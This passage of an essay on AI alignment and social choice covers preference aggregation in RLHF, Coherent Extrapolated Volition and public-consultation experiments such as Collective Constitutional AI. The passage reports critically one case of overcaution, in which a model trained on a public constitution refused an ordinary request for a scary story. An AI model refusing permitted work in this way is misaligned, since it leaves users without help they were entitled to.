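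Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people's preferences depend on features of the answers, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the population's mix of preferences. The developer could then choose a goal other than the highest average. Suppose one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but multiplying the utilities of two people, one from each half, gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second. A developer who wants to avoid large inequalities could train the chatbot to maximise this product.

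The extra comparisons help only if the developer records which ones came from the same person and uses a method that takes this into account. Gölz and colleagues proved that the Borda rule and maximal lotteries, which use only the totals, can still lose just as much when each person makes several comparisons.

People's judgements can also depend on how the question is worded. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) describes CoVal, a dataset in which people rank four AI responses to an ethical prompt twice, once by their own preference and once by what they think would be best for the world. They can also mark responses as unacceptable. Someone might prefer blunt advice about the loan but think the world is better off with chatbots that leave such decisions to families. Most training data don't record which of these questions an annotator was answering.

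### Counting each person's gains and losses

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* offers a newer way to see how any of these methods affects particular people. It describes answers by a list of features, and each person by a vector θ that says how much they care about each feature. When a model chooses between two answers, α is the difference between their features and p is the chance that the model picks the first. The model's impact is then another vector:

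ψ = average over all questions of α × (p − ½)

The impact ψ measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would. To calculate a person's gain from the model, θ · ψ, we multiply the impact on each feature by how much the person cares about that feature, given by θ, and add up the results.

Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that can reply either warmly or in detail. A warm reply has one unit more warmth and one unit less detail than a detailed reply. Ana gives warmth a weight of 3 and detail a weight of 1, while Ben gives warmth a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 2. Compared with choosing by coin toss, always replying warmly adds half a unit of warmth and removes half a unit of detail on average. Ana's change in benefit is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and Ben's is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Always replying warmly still gives the highest total benefit, even though it leaves Ben worse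 off than a coin toss would.

A developer could limit how much anyone may lose. If the limit is 0.25, the assistant should be warm 75% of the time. Ana then gains 0.5, Ben loses 0.25, and their total gain falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If nobody may lose anything, the assistant has to keep using the coin toss, and the total gain is zero. The limit is less restrictive when the assistant answers many kinds of questions, because it could make up Ben's loss by deferring to him on questions that matter less to Ana.

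Because each person's gain is a simple sum, finding the best model within such limits is a standard optimisation problem. The paper proves that the solution is the model that maximises a weighted total, with extra weight for people who would otherwise lose too much. In Harsanyi's terms, setting a limit on harm is therefore a way of choosing the weights.

The paper also proves a result about ordinary RLHF. If the questions in training are like the ones the model will face later, RLHF gives each person the same average gain as a model that answers every question by picking an annotator at random and following that person's choice. If Ana and Ben are the only annotators and both choose consistently, the gains are the same as if a coin toss decided whom to follow, and Ana gets no extra weight for caring more. This is compatible with the Borda theorem because it concerns a model that still chooses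 partly at random, favouring higher-scoring answers, whereas a model trained hard enough will nearly always give the top-scoring answer.

The paper calls RLHF "unanimous" when annotators choose without error, meaning that if everyone has identical preferences about everything, the model follows them. This doesn't contradict Ge and her co-authors, because it is a weaker condition than theirs. They considered people who agree about one pair of answers and disagree about others.

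Picking annotators at random gives nobody a reason to lie, but it can lose almost all the available utility. The worst case is when a small group cares enormously about something and most people slightly prefer the opposite. The researchers didn't find this pattern in any of their four datasets.

For chatbots, they used the Community Alignment dataset, in which people compare language models' responses. They described the responses by 15 features, estimated a preference vector for each of 2,387 annotators, and calculated how much each would gain or lose under different methods. Some annotators did worse than they would have with random answers under RLHF, under a random choice of annotator, and even when the model maximised total utility. Limits on harm protected them, but average gains fell as the limits became stricter. Most of this drop came from protecting a small number of annotators.

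These calculations hold only if 15 features capture what people care about in a response, which the researchers don't claim. They point out that a developer who uses ordinary RLHF also weights people's judgements, by choosing whom to hire as annotators and how many questions to ask each one.

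## Would people's goals converge if they knew more and reflected longer?

RLHF trains AI on the judgements people make now, including some they would take back if they knew more. An annotator might reject a chatbot's advice about a loan because she has misread the interest rate. If an AI aimed instead at what people would want after correcting such mistakes, it might find much less disagreement, perhaps so little that humanity has common goals. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal of this kind.

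### What the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision without helping him, so Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is for box B. To find someone's volition, an AI would model their mind and predict what they would want under better conditions.

Coherent extrapolated volition is what everyone alive would want together under four such conditions. People would know more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes. They would think faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. They would also be more like the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and claims that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and his plan would horrify him once the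 hatred faded, the murder isn't part of his volition. People would also have "grown up farther together", so the AI would predict how they would influence one another as well as what each would conclude alone.

Yudkowsky names three things that limit these predictions. Spread is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you got one and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. You would readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation once you heard the explanation, but a long-distance one would make no sense to you.

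### How much agreement is enough?

People's wishes cohere when many of them strongly want the same thing, their wishes about it are neither spread nor muddled, and nobody strongly opposes it. Strong, clear preferences count for more than weak, muddled ones, so this differs from a majority vote. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake.

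Where the AI can't predict what people will decide, it leaves their options open. If the whole prediction is too chaotic, it leaves the problem unresolved, calls a programmer or shuts down rather than guessing. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything in this sense.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, distinguishes partial from complete failure to converge. Nearly everyone might want to avoid being killed by an AI that makes paperclips, but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then protect people from the paperclip maker and let them choose their own pizzas. If the method found no agreement even about the paperclip maker, Arbital's view is that the method would be at fault and the designers should look for a better definition. That seems reasonable, but it makes it hard to refute the prediction that people will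 converge, since designers can attribute any failure to their definition. Arbital does warn against making a dozen attempts, because the definition that finally passed would probably still have flaws that nobody had noticed.

### A process to start with

Yudkowsky called his proposal an "initial dynamic", a process that runs first and finds out what people want to happen next. They might want a constitution, a legislature or a different kind of AI. In a post to the SL4 mailing list, he wrote that humanity's extrapolated volition might change the process itself. He wanted to allow this because designers make moral mistakes, and an AI with fixed principles would preserve them. He wouldn't even include a bill of rights, because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

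This is also why Yudkowsky started from humanity's combined wishes rather than having the AI grant each person their own. People who decide together can later choose to give everyone control over their own life, but if the AI gave everyone that control from the start, nobody could revise the rules about how individuals affect one another. He also worried that an AI looking only at a six-month-old's mind might not find any wish to grow into a human adult.

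He declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it, because he had confused a process for choosing a future with a description of a future he would like to live in. He now thought his rules about agreement could do harm at the start, because people who had to compromise on everything could hardly ever agree to replace that rule. But the process still needs some way to combine people's wishes, and in several places the essay assumes a majority of extrapolated people would decide.

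Arbital describes coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a second advanced AI, because builders would be unlikely to get anything so complicated right on their first try. The first AI would carry out a more limited task that got humanity out of immediate danger.

### Why people might come to agree

People's goals might converge because some disagreements come from a lack of knowledge or reflection. Two parents who disagree about a vaccine may both want healthy children and differ only about the side effects, so better information would settle the matter. Other people disagree because one of them hasn't thought a plan through, or is acting on an impulse he would rather not have. Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to remove many disagreements like these.

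He also argues that love adds up and hatred cancels out. If two groups hate each other, each opposes what the other wants. But people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who wish everyone well, all want much the same thing. This argument works for pairs of enemies, but it fails if 95% of people despise the same 5%, because their hatred adds up too.

Yudkowsky saw a similar danger. If 80% of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to let anyone create and torture artificial minds, or to exclude the other 20% from later decisions. He didn't want to build in a rule against such votes, but he would let the designers refuse to start the AI. They might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge would have a difficult job if Yudkowsky is right that even a good future would horrify us in some way, just as the America of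 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800.

Arbital suggests giving a veto to the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. After a veto, the AI would start again without the parts of anyone's wishes that would ignore other people's welfare if given the power. This might protect the 20%, but it would give the contributors more influence than everyone else.

More knowledge can also create disagreement. Suppose Ana and Chloe both oppose a new road, Ana because she thinks it would make traffic worse and Chloe because it would destroy a wood. If they learn that the road would reduce traffic, Ana will change her mind and Chloe won't. Some of today's agreement and some of today's disagreement rest on mistakes, so correcting those mistakes could increase or reduce agreement.

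Arbital compares people who disagree about values to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree that experiments can settle it. The comparison gives people a reason to agree on a method before they know its results. It gives them less reason to expect the same answer, because the scientists are measuring the same thing, whereas Ana and Chloe start reflecting with different minds. Arbital itself calls it unlikely that everyone is asking the same moral question.

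### Does the order of the arguments matter?

Suppose Ben can't decide between a job abroad and staying near his elderly father, and he judges each new argument by the principles he already accepts. He hears one argument for family loyalty and an equally good one for living his own life. If he hears the argument for loyalty first, he will accept it and find the other one selfish. If he hears it second, he will find it sentimental. Either way, he ends up with the same facts and arguments. If ten independent moral questions worked like this, Ben could end up with any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets of values.

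A more careful Ben would go back to the first argument after hearing the second. That would remove some of the effect of the order he heard them in, but what he does in the meantime may also change what he cares about. After five years of looking after his father, he might not be able to imagine having left. Yudkowsky says something similar about Fred, who would need years of education before he could design an AI, and might design quite different ones depending on how those years went. Yudkowsky would count such differences as spread, so the AI would leave the decision open. That is cautious, but it means the AI can do less for people whose values depend more on such accidents.

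If an AI simulated people growing up together, they could come to agree on goals that depended on chance. In a simple model, an urn starts with one green ball and one white ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of green balls gradually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If opinions spread in a similar way, because people hear popular views more often, public opinion would become stable in every simulated history but could differ between them. An AI would therefore need to find the same result in many histories, not just wide agreement at the end of one, before concluding that it knew what humanity wants.

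The designers' choices could also affect the result, as they would for Novikov's superintelligence. Yudkowsky would let the AI try another order of evaluation if the first produced no coherence. He admits that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, but he doesn't mind as long as people end up somewhere nice to live.

### Conflicts that survive full information

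Chloe works on Saturday evenings, so she would miss the robot's dinner no matter how much she knew. Ana and Ben could know everything about a concert and still both want the only ticket. They might become more generous if they were more like the people they wished to be, but two generous parents who each had a sick child would still be in conflict over a single dose of medicine.

An advanced AI might produce so much medicine and so many concerts that these conflicts hardly matter. According to a comment on the Arbital page, that works for people who just want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the wider world. For example, one person might want to fill other planets with happy people, while another wants to leave those planets untouched.

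Doing nothing about such conflicts isn't neutral either. The comment gives the example of someone who becomes dictator of the world and wants to treat people decently. He could share out all resources equally or leave them where they are, and people could justifiably object to either choice. An AI that left resources where they are because people disagreed about how to distribute them would favour those who already had the most.

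### What if our values are accidents of evolution?

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss the argument that natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth. They compare this to learning that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia because you took a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you would no longer be justified in holding it. Similarly, if we want revenge because wanting it helped our ancestors survive, the strength of our desire is no evidence that revenge is right. Philosophers have made similar arguments against selfishness and against favouring our own species, and some have applied them to all moral beliefs.

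People who knew more would know where their values came from. Dale and Saad don't argue directly about whether people would converge, but they point out that this knowledge could affect which extrapolations are coherent. If everyone gave up their hostility to outsiders on learning that it had evolved, their wishes would fit together better. However, Dale and Saad warn that an AI might apply the same reasoning too widely and discard well-founded beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

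People who know the same biology could still disagree about which values to give up. Ana might give up both her hostility to outsiders and her special concern for her family, while Ben gives up only his hostility. Chloe might give up neither, because she thinks a value's origin is irrelevant to whether she should keep it. Philosophers who have studied these arguments for years still disagree about them, which is some evidence that knowledge and reflection aren't enough to produce agreement.

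One response is that moral truth depends on our attitudes, so evolution had no independent truth to track. The philosopher Sharon Street holds that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's moral attitudes. Her view fits Yudkowsky's proposal well, but it doesn't guarantee convergence. On Street's view, a species that had evolved differently could have had different moral facts, and people who start with different attitudes might reach different conclusions.

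### A parliament of extrapolated people

If people still disagree after reflection, the AI needs a rule for combining their preferences. Arbital discusses one option, the parliamentary model, which Nick Bostrom designed for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Delegates for each theory sit in an imaginary parliament, where they can give way on some issues to win on others. If the delegates represented people instead, a small group could protect what it cared about most, such as animals.

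The delegates also need a fallback if they can't agree. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen delegate would become dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives great power to people who want to hurt others. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. The other 99% value that hell at −100, the best possible future at 1, and getting nothing at 0. If negotiations fail, their expected utility is at most 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would rather get nothing, so the 1% can demand all the world's resources in return for not hurting anyone. Yudkowsky accepted this objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He wrote that people who might miss such a problem, possibly including himself, aren't reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

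Dropping the lottery and letting the majority decide would allow 51% of people to do whatever they liked to the other 49%. Another possible fix is to allow only options that leave nobody worse off than having no AI. But if one fanatic thinks an AI that spares heretics is worse than no AI, and one heretic thinks the same of an AI that punishes him, no option passes the test. Defenders reply that the fanatic might change his mind on reflection, or that the delegates might find a deal nobody has thought of. They may be right about most fanatics, but a single one among eight billion people who didn't change his mind would still rule out every option that spares heretics.

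Dale and Saad propose a different kind of parliament, made up of AI systems with different outlooks, which acts only when enough of them agree. They intend it to stop a single persuasive argument from leading a powerful AI astray. As a test, they suggest giving three copies of the language model GPT-4 different moral views and showing them fabricated evidence that humans came to see premature death as bad through an evolutionary accident. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent the killing. Dale and Saad admit that the approach is less suitable where doing nothing is dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway.

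### Is what the group wants good for each member?

A more general objection applies to any AI that takes its goals from a whole population, whichever rule it uses. A very capable AI would be good at achieving its goals for your life, so you would need some influence over those goals. But you would be only one of billions of people deciding them.

Suppose Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, but everyone else wants the AI to make him stop liking it. Dave and the others feel equally strongly about this, agree about everything else, and have no views on personal freedom. If the AI leaves Dave alone, it isn't doing what the group wants, and if it changes him, he has no real say over its goals for him. Critics say this shows that no AI can both do what a group wants and guarantee each member that kind of say, which they think people need in order to be safe.

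The critics compare a group and its members to a person and his cells. If Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and leave no living body behind, an AI that does what he wants will destroy all his cells. They see no more reason to expect that doing what humanity wants would be good for individual people than that doing what Gregg wants would be good for his cells.

This comparison goes too far, because the group's wishes are built from its members' preferences, while Gregg's wishes aren't built from his cells' preferences. An AI that followed Harsanyi's weighted sum, for example, would never overrule a unanimous preference. It could still sacrifice Dave, and how often it would make such sacrifices depends on how much people would value one another's freedom after reflection. The example assumes that they wouldn't value it at all.

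Yudkowsky replied to a similar complaint from a libertarian that building individual rights into the process would impose the designers' views on humanity, and that a majority could add such rights later. Those rights would protect Dave only if the majority added them before the AI interfered with him.

Other people reply that developers are unlikely to give their first very powerful AI a goal of this kind, because an AI that follows instructions is easier to build and developers would rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's. Current chatbots, which answer to companies and their customers, fit this prediction. But the prediction on Arbital is also that a more limited AI will come first, so developers could still face the choice of a collective goal later.

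The critics add that whoever controlled the first AI might have to choose a collective goal quickly, for fear of losing power to people with different values. Asking the AI which goal was best wouldn't settle the choice, because the AI would need a standard for judging goals. Those who make the reply accept much of this, but think it is more urgent to study the goals developers are actually giving their systems.

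### Would one ordinary person be enough?

Perhaps an AI doesn't need to know what humanity wants. Some people think the outcome would be good enough if a superintelligence served almost any psychologically normal person. Hardly anyone wants to turn the world into paperclips, and someone with even a little goodwill towards strangers could use such an AI to make the poorest people much better off. Animals would be at greater risk, since their treatment would depend on how much that person cared about them.

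This view also relies on people agreeing. If almost any ordinary person's wishes would be good enough for an AI to follow, ordinary people must already largely agree on the most important questions, and an AI that extrapolated everyone's wishes should find that agreement too. The two approaches differ more on other questions, because an AI that served one person would settle every remaining disagreement in that person's favour. Dale and Saad say that systems able to shape humanity's whole future shouldn't depend on one person's whims.

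The person in control probably wouldn't be typical either, since people would compete for the position and the most ruthless might win. Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone partly to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI.

Another answer is that one person's goals might not last. If each generation of AI builds the next, small changes in their goals could add up. Each generation of our fish ancestors produced offspring much like themselves, yet hundreds of millions of years later we care about religion and politics. Engineers, unlike evolution, may find ways to limit this drift. If they can't, an AI that started with everyone's wishes would have the same problem.

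## Can consulting the public tell an AI what humanity wants?

Companies can ask people what they want now, though nobody can yet build an AI that predicts what eight billion people would want after years of reflection. Konya and colleagues believe such consultations could measure the "will of humanity". The experiments so far have involved between a hundred and a few thousand people, and most found a good deal of agreement. How much an AI can learn from that agreement depends on how the organisers obtained it and what they did with the questions that divided people.

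### From votes to a trained model

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran one of the earliest experiments in consulting the public, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The experiment built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible answers using written principles, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly". These comparisons replace many of the human comparisons used in RLHF. Anthropic had chosen the principles for its Claude models itself, but here the two organisations tried to get them from the public.

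The organisers made choices at every step that could have changed the result.

1. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but not in race, which the survey company's tools didn't cover. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. People who paid no attention to AI therefore had no say.
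2. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Seven of these came from Anthropic's own principles.
3. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on a modified version of Polis, a platform for online consultations. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
4. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Some participants may have wanted the developers to change that.
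5. Software sorted the participants into groups of people who voted alike. It found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.
6. The organisers gave each statement a score by multiplying the share of people who agreed with it in one group by the share in the other. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's principles. The lowest score that got in was 0.723.
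7. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model, which produced a "public constitution" of 75 principles.
8. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. All the principles had equal weight, although participants probably cared about some more than others.

The multiplication in step 6 protects minorities. Suppose two thirds of the participants belong to the larger group. If everyone in that group and 60% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 87% support overall, but its score is only 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. A statement supported by 78% of each group scores slightly higher, at 0.61.

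*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is still a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The scoring method protects only minorities large and distinctive enough to form their own group. A statement that 10% of each group rejects for religious reasons still scores 0.81 and goes into the constitution.

The cut-off is also more precise than the votes can justify. The 275 statements received at most about 139 votes each on average, roughly 50 of them from the smaller group. With 50 votes, a result of 85% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were close to the cut-off, and chance probably decided which of them got in.

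### Agreement on the easy questions

For a typical statement, the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed was 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues conclude that public participation could transcend partisan divides. But some of this agreement comes from how vague the statements are. The public constitution tells the model to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", the one that is "most worthwhile" and the one that is "most acceptable". Hardly anyone would vote against these instructions, and they don't help a model choose between two answers that different people consider good.

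The two groups did disagree about two statements written by the organisers, one that an AI should put the common good before individual rights and the other that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither scored high enough to be included in the constitution. A chatbot asked about banning cars from a city centre still has to answer, and its answer will depend on the rest of its training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

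About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model gave less stereotyped answers in all nine categories of a test for social bias, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability, which participants had emphasised. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, while the other said it had no view.

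Some of the effects were probably not what voters had in mind. The public model refused to tell a very scary story about death, apparently because one of its principles was "Choose the response that is least scary". People who want an AI not to be scary may still want it to tell scary stories when asked.

The public model's answers also matched Americans' political opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model's, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. That may be what participants wanted, since many of them asked for an impartial AI. So comparing a model's opinions with the public's is a poor test of whether it does what the public wants. The experiment also didn't directly measure how well the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) reported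 that researchers had not yet studied how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

### Ranking answers for OpenAI

In August 2025, OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, a study that asked people about examples instead of principles. It included about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and roughly a third living in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained each ranking. OpenAI had selected the prompts and generated the responses.

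OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec by having its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to that document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures how well participants agreed with OpenAI's rules, as one of its models interpreted them, not how well they agreed with one another. If OpenAI counted pairs of responses, two people could each agree with the model on 80% of the pairs but with each other on only 60%. A random ranking would agree with anyone on about half of the pairs.

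OpenAI then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to the participants' views. A researcher proposed some after reading the responses, and an AI model generated others from patterns in the disagreements. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, postponed others, and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change rules at the top of its hierarchy of instructions. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for future research.

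OpenAI had a sensible reason for not simply adopting what people preferred, since someone ranking four answers to a single political question isn't thinking about what would happen if millions of people used the same system to produce propaganda. But OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, so its staff and models decided what the participants had meant. The direct result was a set of changes that OpenAI promised to make in the next version of a document. The study did not include training a model on the participants' rankings and testing how it behaved.

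### Helping people find common ground

These two projects mostly recorded the views people already had. Deliberation gives people a chance to change their minds, and AI can help with it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere described the "Habermas Machine", a language model that mediates between people in small groups. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher whose theory of communication inspired it. British participants used it to discuss subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage.

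Each member of a group writes an opinion, and the model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse. It estimates how each member would rank the drafts and combines the rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method. Members then criticise the winning draft, and the model revises it. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views often moved closer together after deliberation. The AI also wrote statements in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*.

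Developers trained the machine to maximise the group's approval, and a statement can win approval by being vague, as some statements in the public constitution did. The participants' views may also have moved towards a persuasive text rather than towards one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from Communications of the ACM, finds the results statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships that deliberation depends on. None of the study's statements became rules for an AI, but a developer could use the same method to find rules that a divided group would accept.

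*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) describes a more international effort, which began with public deliberations held by Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. It has grown into a consortium of several companies that asks people around the world how AI companies should design their products. Rose, who worked at Meta when the programme began, presents it as evidence that companies can consult people on this scale, which is a weaker claim than saying that people in different countries agree.

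### Describing a disagreement instead of settling it

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) wanted a short list of statements that would represent different opinions in proportion to how many people held them, rather than one statement that everybody could accept. They asked 100 Americans to describe their views on abortion at length and used the language model GPT-4o to turn the answers into five statements.

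Their method first looks for a statement that 20 of the 100 participants would rate very highly. It assigns that statement to the 20 people predicted to like it most, then repeats the process with the other 80. The model predicts all the ratings because participants never see the new statements. When Fish and colleagues tested the model on statements that people had rated, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

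If the model answered perfectly, the method would guarantee a property called balanced justified representation. Suppose *n* people receive *k* statements, with about *n*/*k* people assigned to each. The list fails if there is a group of at least *n*/*k* people, a statement and a rating such that

- everyone in the group would give the statement at least that rating, and
- everyone in the group gives their own assigned statement a lower one.

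With 100 people and five statements, the list would fail if 20 people would all have rated a total ban "excellent" but each rated their assigned statement lower.

Three of the method's five statements clearly favoured abortion rights and one clearly opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. Fish and colleagues showed the list to 100 new people and assigned 20 of them to each statement, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating. Eighty-four said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

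Part of this success comes from matching people to statements they had already rated. A simpler method did nearly as well. When Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked it for five statements, 78 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented. The largest group with a complaint of the kind described above had nine people under the simpler method and five under their own method, both well short of 20.

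Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the guarantee in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* to cases where the model makes mistakes and the list has a word limit. If nine people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, their method gives the majority's opinion nine tenths of the words. They also mention a trial of the original method in which hundreds of participants gave their views on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. It produced five statements representing Americans' views, but a developer choosing a default setting can't follow five conflicting statements. The method describes the disagreement accurately, but someone still has to decide what the AI should do about it.

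### Does an opinion give permission?

A poll in which 60% of people prefer a candidate doesn't make her mayor, even if it measures opinion better than the election does. An election authorises the winner to act on the voters' behalf. People know they are making a decision when they vote, every eligible person can take part, and the loser has to accept the result.

Four questions help to tell them apart: who takes part, who sets the agenda, whom the result binds, and who can change it later.

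| | Who took part | Who set the agenda | Whom the result bound | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Organisers, then participants | Only the experimental model | Organisers |
| OpenAI's study | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | Nobody | OpenAI |
| Habermas Machine | Small British groups | Researchers | Nobody | Group members, by criticising drafts |
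| Generative social choice | 200 Americans | Researchers | Nobody | Researchers |

All four are measurements. Participants had the most control over the agenda in Collective Constitutional AI, because they could add statements for others to vote on. The instructions told them that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". But in their paper, Huang and colleagues avoid strong claims that the results represent the will of the American public.

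Measurements can still give a company a good reason to change a default setting that most participants dislike, even if nothing obliges it to. But the company can't tell a user who objects to the new setting that she, or someone acting for her, agreed to it. OpenAI claims too much in *Our approach to the Model Spec* when it describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", because the participants gave advice and OpenAI decided what to do with it.

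Predicting people's views more accurately wouldn't give an AI their authorisation either. A language model might correctly predict that Chloe would accept a cleaning rota, but the rota wouldn't bind her until she accepted it. Fish and colleagues propose a partial remedy for important decisions. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the AI's, and would adopt the AI's list only if the votes revealed no large group that the list had neglected. This would let participants decide whether to adopt the list, but adopting a rule for an AI would need a further vote.

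### A council that chooses constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a "People's AI Constitution Council" with some binding force. Its members, 100 randomly selected Americans, would take a three-month course on AI and then serve for two years. The council would choose three constitutions for AI models, and the federal government would buy only models that followed one of them. AI companies could still sell other models elsewhere, and could ignore the council if they gave up federal contracts. Frazier expects that few would opt out, and that many private customers would also prefer models that met the federal standard.

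The council would select constitutions drafted by others. AI companies and research organisations could submit candidates, and so could any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government agency, would check the submissions for risks and evaluate how models trained on them behaved. It could also recall the council if AI advanced so far that a constitution no longer worked. Later councils could keep, amend or replace the constitutions.

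Choosing between complete documents has an advantage over voting on separate principles, because a single author can check each document for contradictions before the council sees it. A council that voted clause by clause could approve rules that contradict one another, much as the tenants accepted every reason for buying a robot but rejected the robot itself. The problem could return when later councils amend the document.

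Frazier calls his proposal a sketch and admits that it may have fatal flaws in its details. There are at least four serious objections.

- Companies and officials would have a lot of influence over the agenda. They would prepare the council's training materials, and companies could submit their own constitutions. A council that can only select could reject a bad rule, but couldn't write a good one that every candidate lacked. Public submissions reduce this problem for causes that can collect 100,000 signatures.
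- A majority might choose all three constitutions. If each place went to the most popular candidate, 51 members who agreed with one another could fill all three. A proportional rule could instead guarantee one place to any 34 members who agreed on a candidate. Companies would still pick which of the three to follow, and might all pick the same one.
- A hundred people is a small sample. In a simple lottery, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have no members on the council about 37% of the time. Organisers could reserve places for particular groups, but they would first have to decide which groups mattered.
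- Only Americans could serve, although people all over the world use the same models.

A constitution also may not control a model well enough for the choice of constitution to matter. Frazier says constitutions have proved very effective. But the model that refused to tell a scary story was following its constitution, in a way that the people who voted on it may not have wanted. Council members would need to see how models trained on each constitution behave, and demonstrating this is probably the most valuable thing the agency could do.

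Rose sees the council as a possible step from public input to public oversight, and argues that involving people in such decisions would restore their trust in institutions. He cites Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, who links her government's online consultations and other reforms to a rise in citizens' trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. Much else changed in Taiwan in those years, including the government, so it is hard to know how much the consultations contributed. People can also trust a company without having given it any authority.

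### Would the council make the public an agent?

The participants in Collective Constitutional AI didn't form a group agent. They had no way of acting together once the voting ended, and none of them was responsible for keeping their principles consistent. Frazier's council would come much closer to meeting List and Pettit's conditions. It would make decisions even when its members disagreed, and could review them when circumstances changed. If it also kept its decisions consistent, it would have goals of its own, which might differ from those of its members.

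That wouldn't make the American public an agent. More than 300 million people would be outside the council, no better able to decide anything together than before. The council would represent them as a good sample represents a population, but three months of training would make its members less typical than when the lottery picked them. A member who changed her mind during the course might be deciding more wisely, but people who hadn't taken it could reasonably say she no longer thought as they did.

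The council could still have the authority to act for a group agent. If Congress established it by law, it would be part of the American state, as a court is, and a company that followed the council's constitutions could say the United States had approved them. Humanity has no legislature that could set up such a body. Governments could create a world council by treaty and choose its members by lottery from every country. That council would resemble humanity much more closely than the United Nations General Assembly does, but its authority would come only from governments, as the World Health Organization's does.

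## If each AI serves its own user, are people served together?

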